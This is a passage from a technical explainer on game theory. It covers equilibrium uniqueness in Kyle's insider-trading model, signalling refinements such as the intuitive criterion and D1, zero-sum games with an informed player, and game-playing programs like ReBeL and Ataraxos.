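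*Is Kyle's equilibrium model stable?* (Çetin and Larsen, 2023) traces this speed to the slope of the best reply, which is zero at the equilibrium. The slope is zero because λ reaches its maximum there. If the insider trades very cautiously, orders contain little information and the price hardly responds to them. If the insider trades very aggressively, even a large order may reflect only a small difference between v and p₀, so the price again responds less to each share ordered. At the maximum between these extremes, a slightly wrong conjecture barely changes λ and therefore barely changes the insider's reply.

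### The commitment version gives the same intensity

For the same reason, it makes no difference here whether the market makers can see the insider's strategy, as long as that strategy is linear.

| Insider's intensity β | λ if market makers see β | Average profit if they see β | Average profit if they assume β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 3.7 | 3 |
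| 4 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 0 |

Both profit columns peak at β = 2. A small change in strategy near that point leaves λ almost unchanged, so the insider gains nothing from having the market makers notice it. In the entry game, by contrast, a small change near the equilibrium could make an indifferent entrant certain to stay out.

If the insider can also add a constant to every order, the commitment version has many solutions and the equilibrium has only one. With commitment, an insider could announce that they will always buy 10 shares more than β(v − p₀). The market makers would subtract 10 from the total and the average profit would still be 4, so every constant is optimal. Without commitment, an insider whom the market makers expect to buy 10 extra shares would buy only 5 extra, so the only consistent constant is 0.

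Kyle considered commitment unrealistic in this market. Trading is anonymous, and an insider who had promised any other strategy would have a strong incentive to cheat.

### Strategies that are not linear

Kyle proved that there is only one equilibrium in which the insider's strategy and the pricing rule are linear. If the pricing rule is linear, the insider's best reply is linear too, even when other strategies are available. But if the market makers conjectured a curved strategy, they would set prices by a curved rule, and a curved strategy might be the best reply to that rule.

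Boulatov, Kyle and Livdan (2012) examined this possibility in *Uniqueness of Equilibrium in the Single-Period Kyle'85 Model*. They wrote the insider's profit as a function of two strategies, the one the insider uses and the one the market makers believe the insider uses, and looked for a strategy that is optimal when the market makers believe the insider uses it. This is the stage equation again, except that the unknown is a whole function. They found only the linear solution among strategies made up of smooth pieces.

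Monteiro and Tourky (2026), in *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium*, removed the smoothness condition. Their theorem covers every strategy that is Borel measurable, which includes practically any rule that one could write down. With the numbers used here, the proof runs as follows:

1. Whatever strategy the insider uses, noise traders lose at most 4 on average if market makers price correctly. They lose exactly 4 only if the strategy is a straight line with slope 2.
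2. Market makers break even, so in equilibrium the insider's average profit equals the noise traders' loss.
3. If the insider's order is optimal at every value of v, that loss is at least 4.

The strategy must therefore be a straight line with slope 2, and the argument about constants shows which one.

The result matters for empirical work because economists widely use estimates of λ to measure how illiquid a market is. If the model had a second equilibrium, a given set of parameters would no longer predict a single λ.

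The straight-line pricing rule depends on the normal distribution. Monteiro and Tourky mention a version in which the share can have only two values, where the equilibrium is still unique but the pricing rule is strongly curved. Rochet and Vila (1991), in *Insider Trading and Market Manipulations*, found a unique equilibrium for every distribution in a related model, where the insider sees the noise traders' order before choosing. That equilibrium also solves an ordinary optimisation problem, which is to minimise the insider's expected gains subject to the condition that no type of insider would rather act like another.

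### Several auctions

Kyle also let the insider trade several times before the value becomes public. Let Σₙ be the variance of the public belief after auction n, which measures how much of the insider's information is still private. The insider's expected profit from later auctions is αₙ(v − pₙ)² plus a constant, where pₙ is the current price. If the noise traders' orders have the same variance σ_u² in every auction, a linear equilibrium must satisfy four equations for each n:

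- λₙ = βₙΣₙ₋₁ / (βₙ²Σₙ₋₁ + σ_u²)
- Σₙ = Σₙ₋₁σ_u² / (βₙ²Σₙ₋₁ + σ_u²)
- βₙ = (1 − 2αₙλₙ) / (2λₙ(1 − αₙλₙ))
- αₙ₋₁ = 1 / (4λₙ(1 − αₙλₙ)).

The equations for λ and Σ come from Bayes' rule and run forward in time, while those for β and α come from the insider's optimisation and run backward. We know Σ only at the start, where it equals σ_v², and α only at the end, where it is 0 because no profits remain. We therefore don't have enough information at either end to start solving the equations.

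Kyle finds the solution by guessing the variance that remains after the last auction, working backward, and then correcting the guess. Suppose there are two auctions, with σ_v = 2 and σ_u = 4 as before, and we guess a final variance of 1. The backward calculation gives an initial variance of 2.89 instead of the required 4. Multiplying all the variances by the same number produces another solution if we also divide every β and α by the square root of that number and multiply every λ by that square root. Here the number is 4/2.89, or 1.384.

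| | Starting from the guess | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | 2.89 | 4 |
| Intensity in the first auction | 1.57 | 1.33 |
| Variance after the first auction | 2 | 2.77 |
| Intensity in the second auction | 2.83 | 2.40 |
| Final variance | 1 | 1.38 |

The insider trades less intensely in the first auction than in the one-auction model, where β was 2, because a large early order would worsen the insider's price in the second. Rescaling replaces the search over all possible beliefs that the backward pass normally requires.

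Each backward step also requires choosing among several solutions. In the first auction, the equation for λ starting from the guess has three solutions, about −0.28, 0.20 and 0.79. Only the middle one gives the insider a maximum, so the linear equilibrium is still unique. Kyle suspected that no other equilibria exist with several auctions but could not prove it, and Monteiro and Tourky's theorem covers only the single-auction case. For continuous trading, *A New Approach for the Continuous Time Kyle-Back Strategic Insider Equilibrium Problem* (2025) gives what it describes as the first uniqueness result that does not assume a special form of equilibrium. The result requires a limit on how fast the insider can trade.

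A unique linear equilibrium can still be hard to reach by repeated best responses. Çetin and Larsen show that with two auctions the procedure converges if it starts close enough, but errors in the first auction's intensity shrink by only about 2 percent per round. With three or more auctions, it can move away from the equilibrium. In one of their tests with three auctions, the procedure started from intensities correct to about nine decimal places but ended at a different fixed point. The intensity in the second auction was −2.16, so the insider would sell an underpriced share. The corresponding λ was about −0.30, so prices would fall when orders rose. The formula for β finds the point where the insider's profit stops changing, but with this λ that point is a minimum, so the fixed point is not an equilibrium.

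### Several solutions to one stage equation

In Kyle's model, noise trading can produce any total order flow, so Bayes' rule always determines beliefs. This alone doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

Suppose 80 percent of workers are able and produce 2, while the rest are less able and produce 1. Employers compete, so they pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. An able worker can take a test at a cost of 0.5, and a less able worker cannot pass it. Anyone who passes therefore earns 2. The wage without a test depends on ŷ, employers' estimate of the probability that an able worker takes the test.

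| Conjecture ŷ | Probability that an untested worker is able | Wage without the test | Wage with the test, less its cost | Able worker's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.50 | Skip the test |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.50 | Skip the test |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Any probability |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 1.50 | Take the test |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Take the test |

There are three solutions, at 0, 0.75 and 1. Unexpected actions are not the reason there are several. Even if nobody is expected to take the test, a pass would show that the worker is able, because only able workers can pass.

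In the entry game, a higher conjecture makes fighting less attractive, so the best-response graph falls and can cross the diagonal only once. With the test, a higher conjecture makes skipping look worse and taking it more attractive, so the graph rises and can cross the diagonal several times. Repeated best responses then lead to 0 from any starting point below 0.75 and to 1 from any point above it.

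The solutions also differ in what people earn. If nobody takes the test, everyone gets 1.80. If all able workers take it, each does so only because the others do, and the able get 1.50 while the less able get 1.

### Later selections that change earlier equations

When a later period has several solutions, the one chosen changes the problem in the period before, as in the public-good game. We can see how by adding an earlier period to the test.

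Suppose all workers first sit a school exam, whose results employers can see. Able workers always pass. Less able workers pass half the time, or always if they cram, which lowers their payoff by 0.3. Anyone who fails must be less able and will earn 1. The probability that someone who passes is able lies between 0.8, if all the less able workers cram, and 0.89, if none do. For any belief in this range, the test still has a solution in which nobody takes it and another in which all able workers do.

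The same exam can lead all less able workers to cram or none of them, depending on what people expect to happen afterwards. If we select the solution without testing, a less able worker who passes the exam earns at least 1.80. Cramming raises the chance of passing by one half, so it is worth at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and all less able workers cram. If we select the solution in which able workers take the test, less able workers earn 1 whether or not they pass, so none of them cram.

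We can also select different solutions at different beliefs. For example, able workers might skip the test if the belief is above 0.85 and take it otherwise. Less able workers then want to cram if few others do, but not if many do. They would be indifferent if passing the exam were worth 1.60, but at a belief of 0.85 the three solutions are worth 1, 1.50 and 1.85 to them. The exam therefore has no solution, and solving backward with these choices would stop here.

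### Education as a signal

Beliefs off the equilibrium path are another source of multiple equilibria. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. Noldeke and van Damme (1990) point out that Spence's analysis was not explicitly game-theoretic, and that his "informational equilibrium" is now called a sequential equilibrium.

The next example keeps the same workers but replaces the test with education, which anyone can acquire and which makes no one more productive. Education level m costs a less able worker m and an able worker m/2. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) uses the same costs and productivities but leaves the share of less able workers unspecified.

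An equilibrium is *separating* if the two types choose different levels, and *pooling* if they choose the same one. In a separating equilibrium, less able workers are recognised and earn 1, so they get no education. Able workers choose some level m and earn 2. Less able workers do not copy them if 2 − m is at most 1, so m must be at least 1. Able workers prefer m to no education if 2 − m/2 is at least 1, so m can be at most 2. Every level from 1 to 2 gives a separating equilibrium.

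When workers pool at the same education level m, the wage is 1.80. A less able worker's payoff, 1.80 − m, must be at least the 1 they could get without education, so every level from 0 to 0.8 gives an equilibrium.

| Equilibrium | Education of less able workers | Education of able workers | Payoff to less able workers | Payoff to able workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest pooling | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
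| Most expensive pooling | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Cheapest separating | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Most expensive separating | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are all equilibria if employers assume that anyone with an unexpected level of education is less able. In the separating equilibrium with the most education, an able worker would like to stop at 1.5, but employers would then pay only 1. Bayes' rule doesn't rule out this belief, because nobody chooses 1.5 in that equilibrium.

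Fixing the belief after unexpected actions can reduce many equilibria to one. Under Vasal and colleagues' formula, an unexpected level of education leaves the belief at 0.8 and the wage at 1.80. Any worker could then get almost 1.80 by choosing a tiny, unexpected amount of education, so the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which no worker gets any education.

### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps took a different approach in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Their *intuitive criterion* asks which types could possibly have gained from an unexpected action. We can apply it to the equilibrium in which nobody gets any education and everyone earns 1.80:

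1. Pick an unexpected level, such as 0.3.
2. Find each type's payoff in the best case, where employers respond with a wage of 2. A less able worker would get 2 − 0.3 = 1.70, which is less than 1.80. An able worker would get 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, which is more.
3. Rule out the types that could not gain. Employers must conclude that a worker with a level of 0.3 is able.
4. Find the lowest wage that employers could offer with this belief. It is 2, so an able worker is sure to gain by choosing 0.3, and the equilibrium fails.

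The same steps eliminate every other pooling equilibrium, and every separating equilibrium in which able workers choose more than 1. For instance, if able workers choose 1.5 in equilibrium, a less able worker could get at most 0.90 by choosing 1.1, which is less than the 1 they get in equilibrium. Employers must therefore attribute 1.1 to an able worker, so an able worker who chooses it gets 1.45 instead of 1.25.

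The separating equilibrium with the least education survives. A less able worker could gain from choosing any level below 1 if employers responded with a wage of 2, so employers may still believe that a worker who chooses such a level is less able. The criterion therefore selects exactly one outcome, the opposite of the one that Vasal and colleagues' formula selects.

In the lecture slides *Lecture 3* (2024), Wolitzky explains why the argument fails with three types. Suppose workers produce 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability, and education level m costs m divided by productivity. In one equilibrium, the two lower types get no education and earn 1.50, while the highest type chooses level 3 and gets 2 after paying for it. A deviation rules out the lowest type only if that type would lose by it even at a wage of 3, which requires a level above 1.5. But a middle type who chose such a level could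 count on a wage of only 2, leaving them with less than 1.25 after the cost of education. Since they already earn 1.50, they have no reason to deviate, and the equilibrium passes the test.

A stricter condition called *D1* eliminates it. D1 rules out a type if some other type would strictly gain from the deviation whenever the first type would at least break even. At a level of 0.6, the lowest type needs a wage of at least 2.10 to break even, the middle type 1.80 and the highest type 2.20. Employers must therefore attribute 0.6 to the middle type and pay 2, which gives that type 1.70 instead of 1.50. D1 selects the least-cost separating equilibrium for any number of types. It comes from *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987), which also defines a milder version, *divine equilibrium*, and proves that one always exists.

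### Should we accept these refinements?

The argument for such refinements is that they discard equilibria that rest on strange beliefs. Employers have little reason to take a level of 1.5 as a sign of low ability when a less able worker would lose by choosing it, whatever they paid. Wolitzky describes this reasoning as an implicit speech in which the worker says that only an able person would have any reason to choose this level. The refinements also leave at least one equilibrium, because every signalling game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium that passes even a condition stricter than D1.

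Joseph Stiglitz objected that the reasoning stops too early. If employers take an education level of 0.3 as proof of ability, all able workers will choose it. Anyone without education must then be less able and will earn 1. But less able workers would then also choose 0.3, which gives them 1.70, so it would no longer be proof of ability. The criterion ruled out less able workers by comparing 1.70 with 1.80, but employers would stop paying 1.80 once they accepted the argument.

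Every able worker can make the speech, and nothing in the criterion implies that only one would. This counts against the reply that an equilibrium only has to withstand a single worker's deviation, which would not change everyone else's wage.

The objection is strongest when less able workers are rare. If they make up 1 percent of the population, pooling without education pays everyone 1.99. The criterion still rules this out, because an able worker could choose an education level of 0.015. It selects the separating equilibrium, in which able workers get 1.50 and the others get 1. Yet if all workers were able, nobody would need education and everyone would earn 2. Cho and Kreps admitted that the criterion is "not completely intuitive", and Kreps later wrote that what counts as intuitive is "largely subjective".

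Several authors have proposed conditions that avoid this result. *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) lets a group of similar types deviate together, so that its test does not select separating equilibria "when they do not make sense". In 1993, George Mailath and two colleagues defined an *undefeated equilibrium* as one that withstands comparison with other complete equilibria, but often several do. Zeng's criterion also compares equilibria, and in games like this one it selects the outcome that is best for the most able type. This is pooling without education if fewer than half of the workers are less able, and the separating equilibrium with the least education if more than half are. In some other games, Zeng's comparisons form a cycle, so the criterion selects no equilibrium.

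Some changes to the model also make off-path beliefs matter less. If employers see education with some noise, as market makers see the insider's order, every observation is possible. If employers have to pay a little to check education, they will not check when they expect everyone to have the same level. Pooling at 0.8 would then fail because workers could skip the education unnoticed, but pooling at 0 would survive.

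Another approach derives the beliefs from experience. In models by Drew Fudenberg and others, workers experiment with different levels before behaviour settles, so employers learn what each level means from workers who chose it. Stiglitz's objection does not apply, because employers do not have to form beliefs by reasoning about a choice that nobody makes. Wolitzky reports that one such model yields a condition always stricter than the intuitive criterion. This condition agrees with D1 when all types value the receiver's responses equally, as workers here value wages. Such learning therefore supports the separating outcome even when pooling would leave every worker better off.

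## Zero-sum games, where the value is easier to find than the strategy

A two-player zero-sum game, in which one player wins what the other loses, may have many equilibria. They all give the same expected payoffs, so we don't need a refinement to choose among them. Player 1's expected payoff in equilibrium is called the *value* of the game. We can compute it by updating beliefs according to whatever strategy a player actually chooses, because announcing a strategy in these games doesn't lower the expected payoff a player can guarantee.

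### Announcing a strategy

Take rock-paper-scissors with one change: any win or loss involving scissors counts double. Player 1 receives the following amounts from player 2:

| | Player 2 plays rock | Player 2 plays paper | Player 2 plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Player 1 plays paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Player 1 plays scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 has to announce a mixed strategy, but not the action drawn from it. If player 1 announces one third for each action, player 2 replies with rock and wins 1/3 on average. But if player 1 announces 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors, no reply wins anything on average. Rock, for example, loses 1 to paper 40 percent of the time and wins 2 from scissors 20 percent of the time, for an average of 0.

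Player 1 can therefore announce this strategy and still be sure of 0 on average. Player 2 could do the same, so player 1 cannot count on more than 0 by keeping the strategy secret. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game. If u(σ, τ) is player 1's expected payoff from the mixed strategies σ and τ, then

max over σ of min over τ of u(σ, τ) = min over τ of max over σ of u(σ, τ).

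The left side is player 1's payoff when player 1 announces first, and the right side is player 1's payoff when player 2 does. The equilibrium payoff without announcements lies between the two, so all three are equal. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) points out the practical consequence that someone who plays an equilibrium strategy in both seats equally often cannot lose on average, whoever the opponent is. This guarantee disappears with three or more players.

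The argument also covers games with several periods. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) prove in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that a game of this kind keeps the same value when both players publicly announce their partial strategies as they go. Announcing a strategy this way is the same kind of commitment that gave the incumbent in the entry game a higher payoff than the equilibrium.

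### A recursion for one informed player

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated zero-sum games in which only one player knows the state. Chance draws the state once and reveals it to player 1, so the state is player 1's type x. In each round, the players choose actions simultaneously and then see each other's actions, but player 2 does not see the payoffs.

Let Vₙ(π) be the value with n rounds left when the public belief is π. Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, write the recursion in a form equivalent to

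Vₙ(π) = max over γ of min over y of [g(π, γ, y) + the sum over a of P(a) × Vₙ₋₁(F(π, γ, a))].

Here γ is player 1's partial strategy, y gives player 2's action probabilities, g is the expected payoff in the current round, and P(a) is the overall probability of action a. With no rounds left, the value is 0. Each step is an optimisation because the update rule uses γ itself rather than a conjecture γ̃. Player 2's actions affect only the current round because they reveal nothing about the state.

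For example, suppose valuable goods are in either the left or the right warehouse, with equal probability. On each of two nights, a thief who knows where the goods are visits one warehouse, and a guard who does not know watches one. The thief gains 1 on each night they visit the warehouse with the goods while the guard watches the other. After each night, the guard learns which warehouse the thief visited, but not whether anything is missing.

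On the last night, the thief goes to the goods and the guard watches the likelier warehouse. If the goods are on the left with probability π, the value of that night is the smaller of π and 1 − π. On the first night, the thief has to weigh immediate theft against giving the location away:

| Probability that the thief visits the goods on the first night | Expected theft that night | Guard's belief that the goods are where the thief went | Expected theft on the second night | Total |
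|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

No other rule for the first night does better than the one in the first row. The thief should therefore pick a warehouse at random on the first night, regardless of what they know, and go to the goods on the second. This guarantees an average of 0.75 whatever the guard does.

### Why the recursion does not give the guard's strategy

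If the thief follows this plan, the guard's belief stays at 0.5 after the first night. Watching either warehouse then leads to the same expected loss, so the guard cannot use the recursion to choose a reply. But some replies lose more than others if the thief changes plan. For example, if the guard tosses a fair coin on both nights, a thief who goes straight to the goods both times takes 1 on average instead of 0.75.

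Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, attribute the difference between the players to whether they can compute the belief. The informed player can compute and control the belief because they know the strategy behind the actions. The uninformed player has to assume a strategy to compute it, and the opponent may be using a different one. If both players have private information, neither can use the recursion to build an optimal strategy.

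The guard can do without beliefs by setting a limit on the thief's expected total for each possible location of the goods. In this game, both limits are 0.75. On the first night, the guard watches each warehouse with probability 0.5. If the thief visits the left one, the expected theft so far is 0.5 if the goods are there and 0 if they are not. That leaves 0.25 for the second night if the goods are on the left and 0.75 if they are on the right. The guard stays within both limits by watching the left warehouse with probability 0.75 on the second night. If the thief goes right first, the guard instead watches the right warehouse with probability 0.75.

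This strategy holds the thief to 0.75 whatever the thief does. It depends on more than the belief, which is 0.5 after either visit. Under every optimal strategy, the guard is 50 percentage points more likely to watch the left warehouse after a visit there than after a visit to the right one. So this game, like the one between Alice and Bob, has no belief-based equilibrium.

Li and Shamma use a similar running account in games that go on forever with discounting. It contains one number for each possible state, so it takes no more memory than a belief. The idea comes from Bernard De Meyer's *dual game*, in which the informed player chooses the state but has an amount deducted from their payoff for that choice. With the right deductions, which correspond to the guard's limits, a strategy that is optimal for the uninformed player in the dual game is also optimal in the original. Gensbittel and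 Oliu-Barton extend this method to games in which both players have private information and their types are related.

### The non-correspondence problem

The same gap appears in the modified rock-paper-scissors after player 1 announces the equilibrium strategy. Every reply is then optimal for player 2, and any of them completes an equilibrium of the game with announcements. But if player 2 uses the same reply in the original game, where player 1 can secretly switch, most of these replies can lose:

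| Player 2's strategy | Average result against the announced strategy | Average result against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | 0 | −2 |
| Always scissors | 0 | −2 |
| One third each | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper, 0.2 scissors | 0 | 0 |

Sokota and colleagues call this the *non-correspondence problem*. In the announced game, player 2 can be careless because player 1 has no chance to take advantage of it. Solving the announced game does give the right strategy for player 1, who moves first, just as the recursion gave the right one for the thief.

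In a longer game, both players can end up with the worst possible strategies. Sokota and colleagues prove this with a coin game that the first player can secretly rig. The second player either opts out for a payoff of 0 or picks heads or tails. The first player then picks a side without seeing that choice. In a fair game, a second player who picks a side wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they do not. In a rigged game, the second player loses 1 whichever side they pick.

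With announcements, there is an equilibrium in which the first player keeps the game fair, the second picks each side half the time, and the first always picks heads. If the first player announced a rigged game, the second would opt out. If the second announced a preference for heads, the first would switch to tails. Without announcements, neither player can respond this way. The second player's strategy then loses every time to a first player who rigs the game, and the first player's strategy loses every time to a second player who picks heads.

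### Restoring the correspondence

As a remedy, Sokota and colleagues propose changing the payoffs slightly so that every stage has only one equilibrium. In the simplest form, each player receives a bonus from the opponent for randomising, equal to α times the *entropy* of the player's action probabilities. Entropy is 0 if one action is certain and about 1.10 if three actions are equally likely. The bonus is a form of *regularisation*, which means adding a small term to make a problem better behaved.

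With the bonus, a player's best reply gives each action a probability proportional to e^(payoff/α). Better actions are likelier, but none has probability zero. We can solve for the equilibrium of the modified rock-paper-scissors at different values of α:

| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most that an opponent can win on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.306 | 0.267 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.413 | 0.386 | 0.201 | 0.017 |
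| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.200 | 0.0014 |

Suppose player 1 announces the strategy in the row for α = 0.1. Excluding the bonus, player 2 would win 0.017 on average with rock and 0.010 with paper, and would lose 0.055 with scissors. Dividing these payoffs by 0.1 and applying the exponential gives weights of 1.19, 1.11 and 0.58, which normalize to probabilities of 0.413, 0.386 and 0.201. Player 2's only best reply is therefore the equilibrium strategy. Player 1's small departures from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) make the actions' payoffs differ by just enough to make this mix optimal for player 2.

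The general proof works forward through the game. The first announced partial strategy always belongs to some equilibrium of the original game, with or without the bonus. After that, the players face a smaller game that may have several equilibria, only some of which fit the equilibrium of the whole game. If the smaller game has only one equilibrium, it must fit, and the same argument applies to the next announcement. In the warehouse game, a small bonus would lead the thief to visit the goods slightly more than half the time on the first night. The guard's belief would then depend on which warehouse the thief visited, and the guard could use that difference to decide how to respond.

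With the bonus, the solution is an equilibrium of a slightly different game. Sokota and colleagues show that an opponent can gain at most αT|ln ε| on average, where T is the number of moves and ε is the lowest probability in the reference strategy towards which the bonus pulls the players. Here T is 2 and ε is 1/3, so the limit at α = 0.1 is 0.22, far above the actual gain of 0.017. The bonus also makes the equilibrium strategy in the announced game a continuous function of the public belief, which is easier for a neural network to learn.

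In experiments, Sokota and colleagues solved the announced versions of this game and of Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards. They measured how much the resulting strategies could lose in the original games:

- Without a bonus, the strategies approached an equilibrium of the announced version of rock-paper-scissors, but they remained easy to beat in the original. A player who answers with a single action can lose 1 or 2 per game.
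- With a constant bonus, the possible loss was smaller but did not vanish. For α = 0.1, it would settle at the 0.017 in the table.
- When α shrank gradually during the calculation, the possible loss approached zero.

Kuhn poker showed the same pattern. These are very small games, and the experiments did not test whether the method could compete with existing poker programs.

### ReBeL

The program ReBeL had dealt with the same gap in another way. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with a card game run by a referee. Each player gets one of 52 cards, but only the referee sees them. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone can then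 update the probabilities of both players' cards.

This game has no private information, so a program can search it somewhat like chess. A position consists of the public history and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. A "move" consists of 156 probabilities, three for each card. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible hands instead of 52 cards.

ReBeL played against itself to train a neural network that estimates the value of each possible hand at a given public belief. To choose an action, it looked a limited number of moves ahead and used the network to value the positions at the end. It repeatedly adjusted both players' strategies with *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a method that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far. Each adjustment changed the beliefs at the end of the search, so ReBeL had to get new values from the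 network.

Opponents do not announce their strategies in live play, and a program that relies on a computed strategy for its opponent can run into the non-correspondence problem. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with the modified rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the search gives (0.4001, 0.3999, 0.2) for player 1, which is almost exactly right. Always playing paper is then a best reply for player 2, with an expected gain of 0.0001, but if player 1 anticipates it, player 1 can win 2 every time with scissors.

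ReBeL avoided this by stopping its search at a random iteration and assuming that both players used the strategies from that iteration. The strategies fluctuate during the search, so the replies to them differ. One iteration may lead to rock and another to paper, but the replies approximate the equilibrium when averaged over all iterations. The opponent does not know which iteration ReBeL picked, so it cannot exploit any single reply.

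Brown and colleagues proved that this procedure approximates a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, provided the network learns the values accurately. With an idealised network, the error in the values shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is now the number of CFR iterations, so four times as many iterations halve it. In 7,500 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em against Dong Kim, a leading professional, ReBeL won an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.069. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets.)

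Sokota and colleagues note that, because of the random iteration, ReBeL had to follow the strategy from one search until the end of the part of the game it had searched, and could not search longer in live play than in training. The network also needed an input for every possible hand, which is impractical in games with much more hidden information.

### Programs of 2025 and 2026

Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and a public belief would need a probability for each. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that avoids this problem by never computing a public belief. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train and beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1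 loss.

Ataraxos learns by playing against itself, with a regularisation term that pulls it towards random moves. This term prevents the strategies from cycling the way repeated best responses do in the entry game. It is strong at first and weakens during training. A second network, trained on the self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see.

Before each move, this network generates possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. Ataraxos plays each candidate move forward from them, using its own strategy for both sides, and averages the results. It then adjusts its move probabilities once, as it would in training. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, give the formula for this kind of step:

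new probability of a ∝ [old probability of a × e^(ηq(a)) × ρ(a)^(ηα)]^(1/(1 + ηα)).

Here q(a) is the estimated value of the move, η is the step size, and α is the strength of the pull towards a reference strategy ρ. Suppose two moves have equal probabilities, both at the start and under ρ, and one is worth 0.1 more. With η = 10 and α = 0.1, a single step raises the better move's probability from 50 to 62 percent. If the values stayed the same, further steps would bring it to 73 percent. Maximisation would instead choose that move every time.

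The search needs guesses only about the pieces hidden from the player to move, rather than a probability for everything either player might hold. But it still needs a conjectured strategy. The belief network interprets the opponent's moves as if Ataraxos had made them, even when the opponent plays differently.

The evidence for such methods is mostly experimental. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reports that regularised learning eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium if the regularisation fades or the reference strategy slowly follows the computed one. That result applies to strategies represented as complete plans or as probabilities of whole sequences of moves. Programs for large games instead learn separate probabilities for each decision, and the paper describes their success as "surprisingly strong". Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses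 in a program that did not adapt to him. This was a demanding test, but it does not give an upper limit on what a perfect opponent could win.

Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, poses a similar problem. To compute a public belief, a program would have to consider every position consistent with the players' common knowledge. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that there can be 10¹⁸ of these, compared with at most 1.6 million in two-player Texas hold'em. Their program, Obscuro, samples a few hundred of the positions that fit its own observations. It leaves out a position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. This can exclude relevant positions, so the search has no general guarantee. Obscuro nevertheless scored 85.1 percent in 1,000 games against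 the previous best program and proved stronger than the best human players.

Self-play can be enough without any of these methods. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned an online strategy game with hidden information, using only wins and losses as feedback. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

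Other researchers continue to search over public beliefs. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) does this in competitive Pokémon battles, with a network that estimates a value for each private state, as ReBeL's did. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) addresses the gap between values and strategies more directly. Its method computes what one player's current strategy guarantees against the opponent's best response, then uses the result to improve that strategy one stage at a time. The continuation values therefore describe what a particular strategy can secure, whereas the recursion for the thief and the guard gives only the value of the game.

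## Computing solutions in practice

Outside zero-sum games, different equilibria can give different payoffs, so it matters which solution a program finds. The backward pass needs a solution of the stage equation at every belief in every period. At a single belief, we can sometimes find all the solutions by checking a finite list of cases.

### Listing the cases

Suppose each player has two actions, such as contributing to a public good or not. A type's partial strategy is then a single number, its probability of contributing. This number must be 1 if contributing has a higher expected payoff than abstaining, and 0 if it has a lower one. A type can randomise only if both actions have the same expected payoff.

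Two players with two types each have four of these probabilities, and each is 0, 1 or strictly between. Vasal and colleagues therefore divide the possible solutions into 3⁴ = 81 cases:

| Types that randomise | Number of cases | Equations to solve | Signs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

For each type that does not randomise, we need only check the sign of its gain from contributing, so more than half of the cases require at most one equation. This method is a form of *support enumeration*, where a strategy's *support* is the set of actions it uses with positive probability.

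We can try it on the first period of the two-period public-good game, using the same second-period solution as before. If high-cost players never contribute, nine cases remain. In four of them, low-cost players do not randomise either:

| Low-cost players who contribute | Gain from contributing for a low-cost player 1 | Gain from contributing for a low-cost player 2 | Solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
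| Neither | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| Only player 2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Only player 1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | Yes |
| Both | −0.28 | −0.28 | No |

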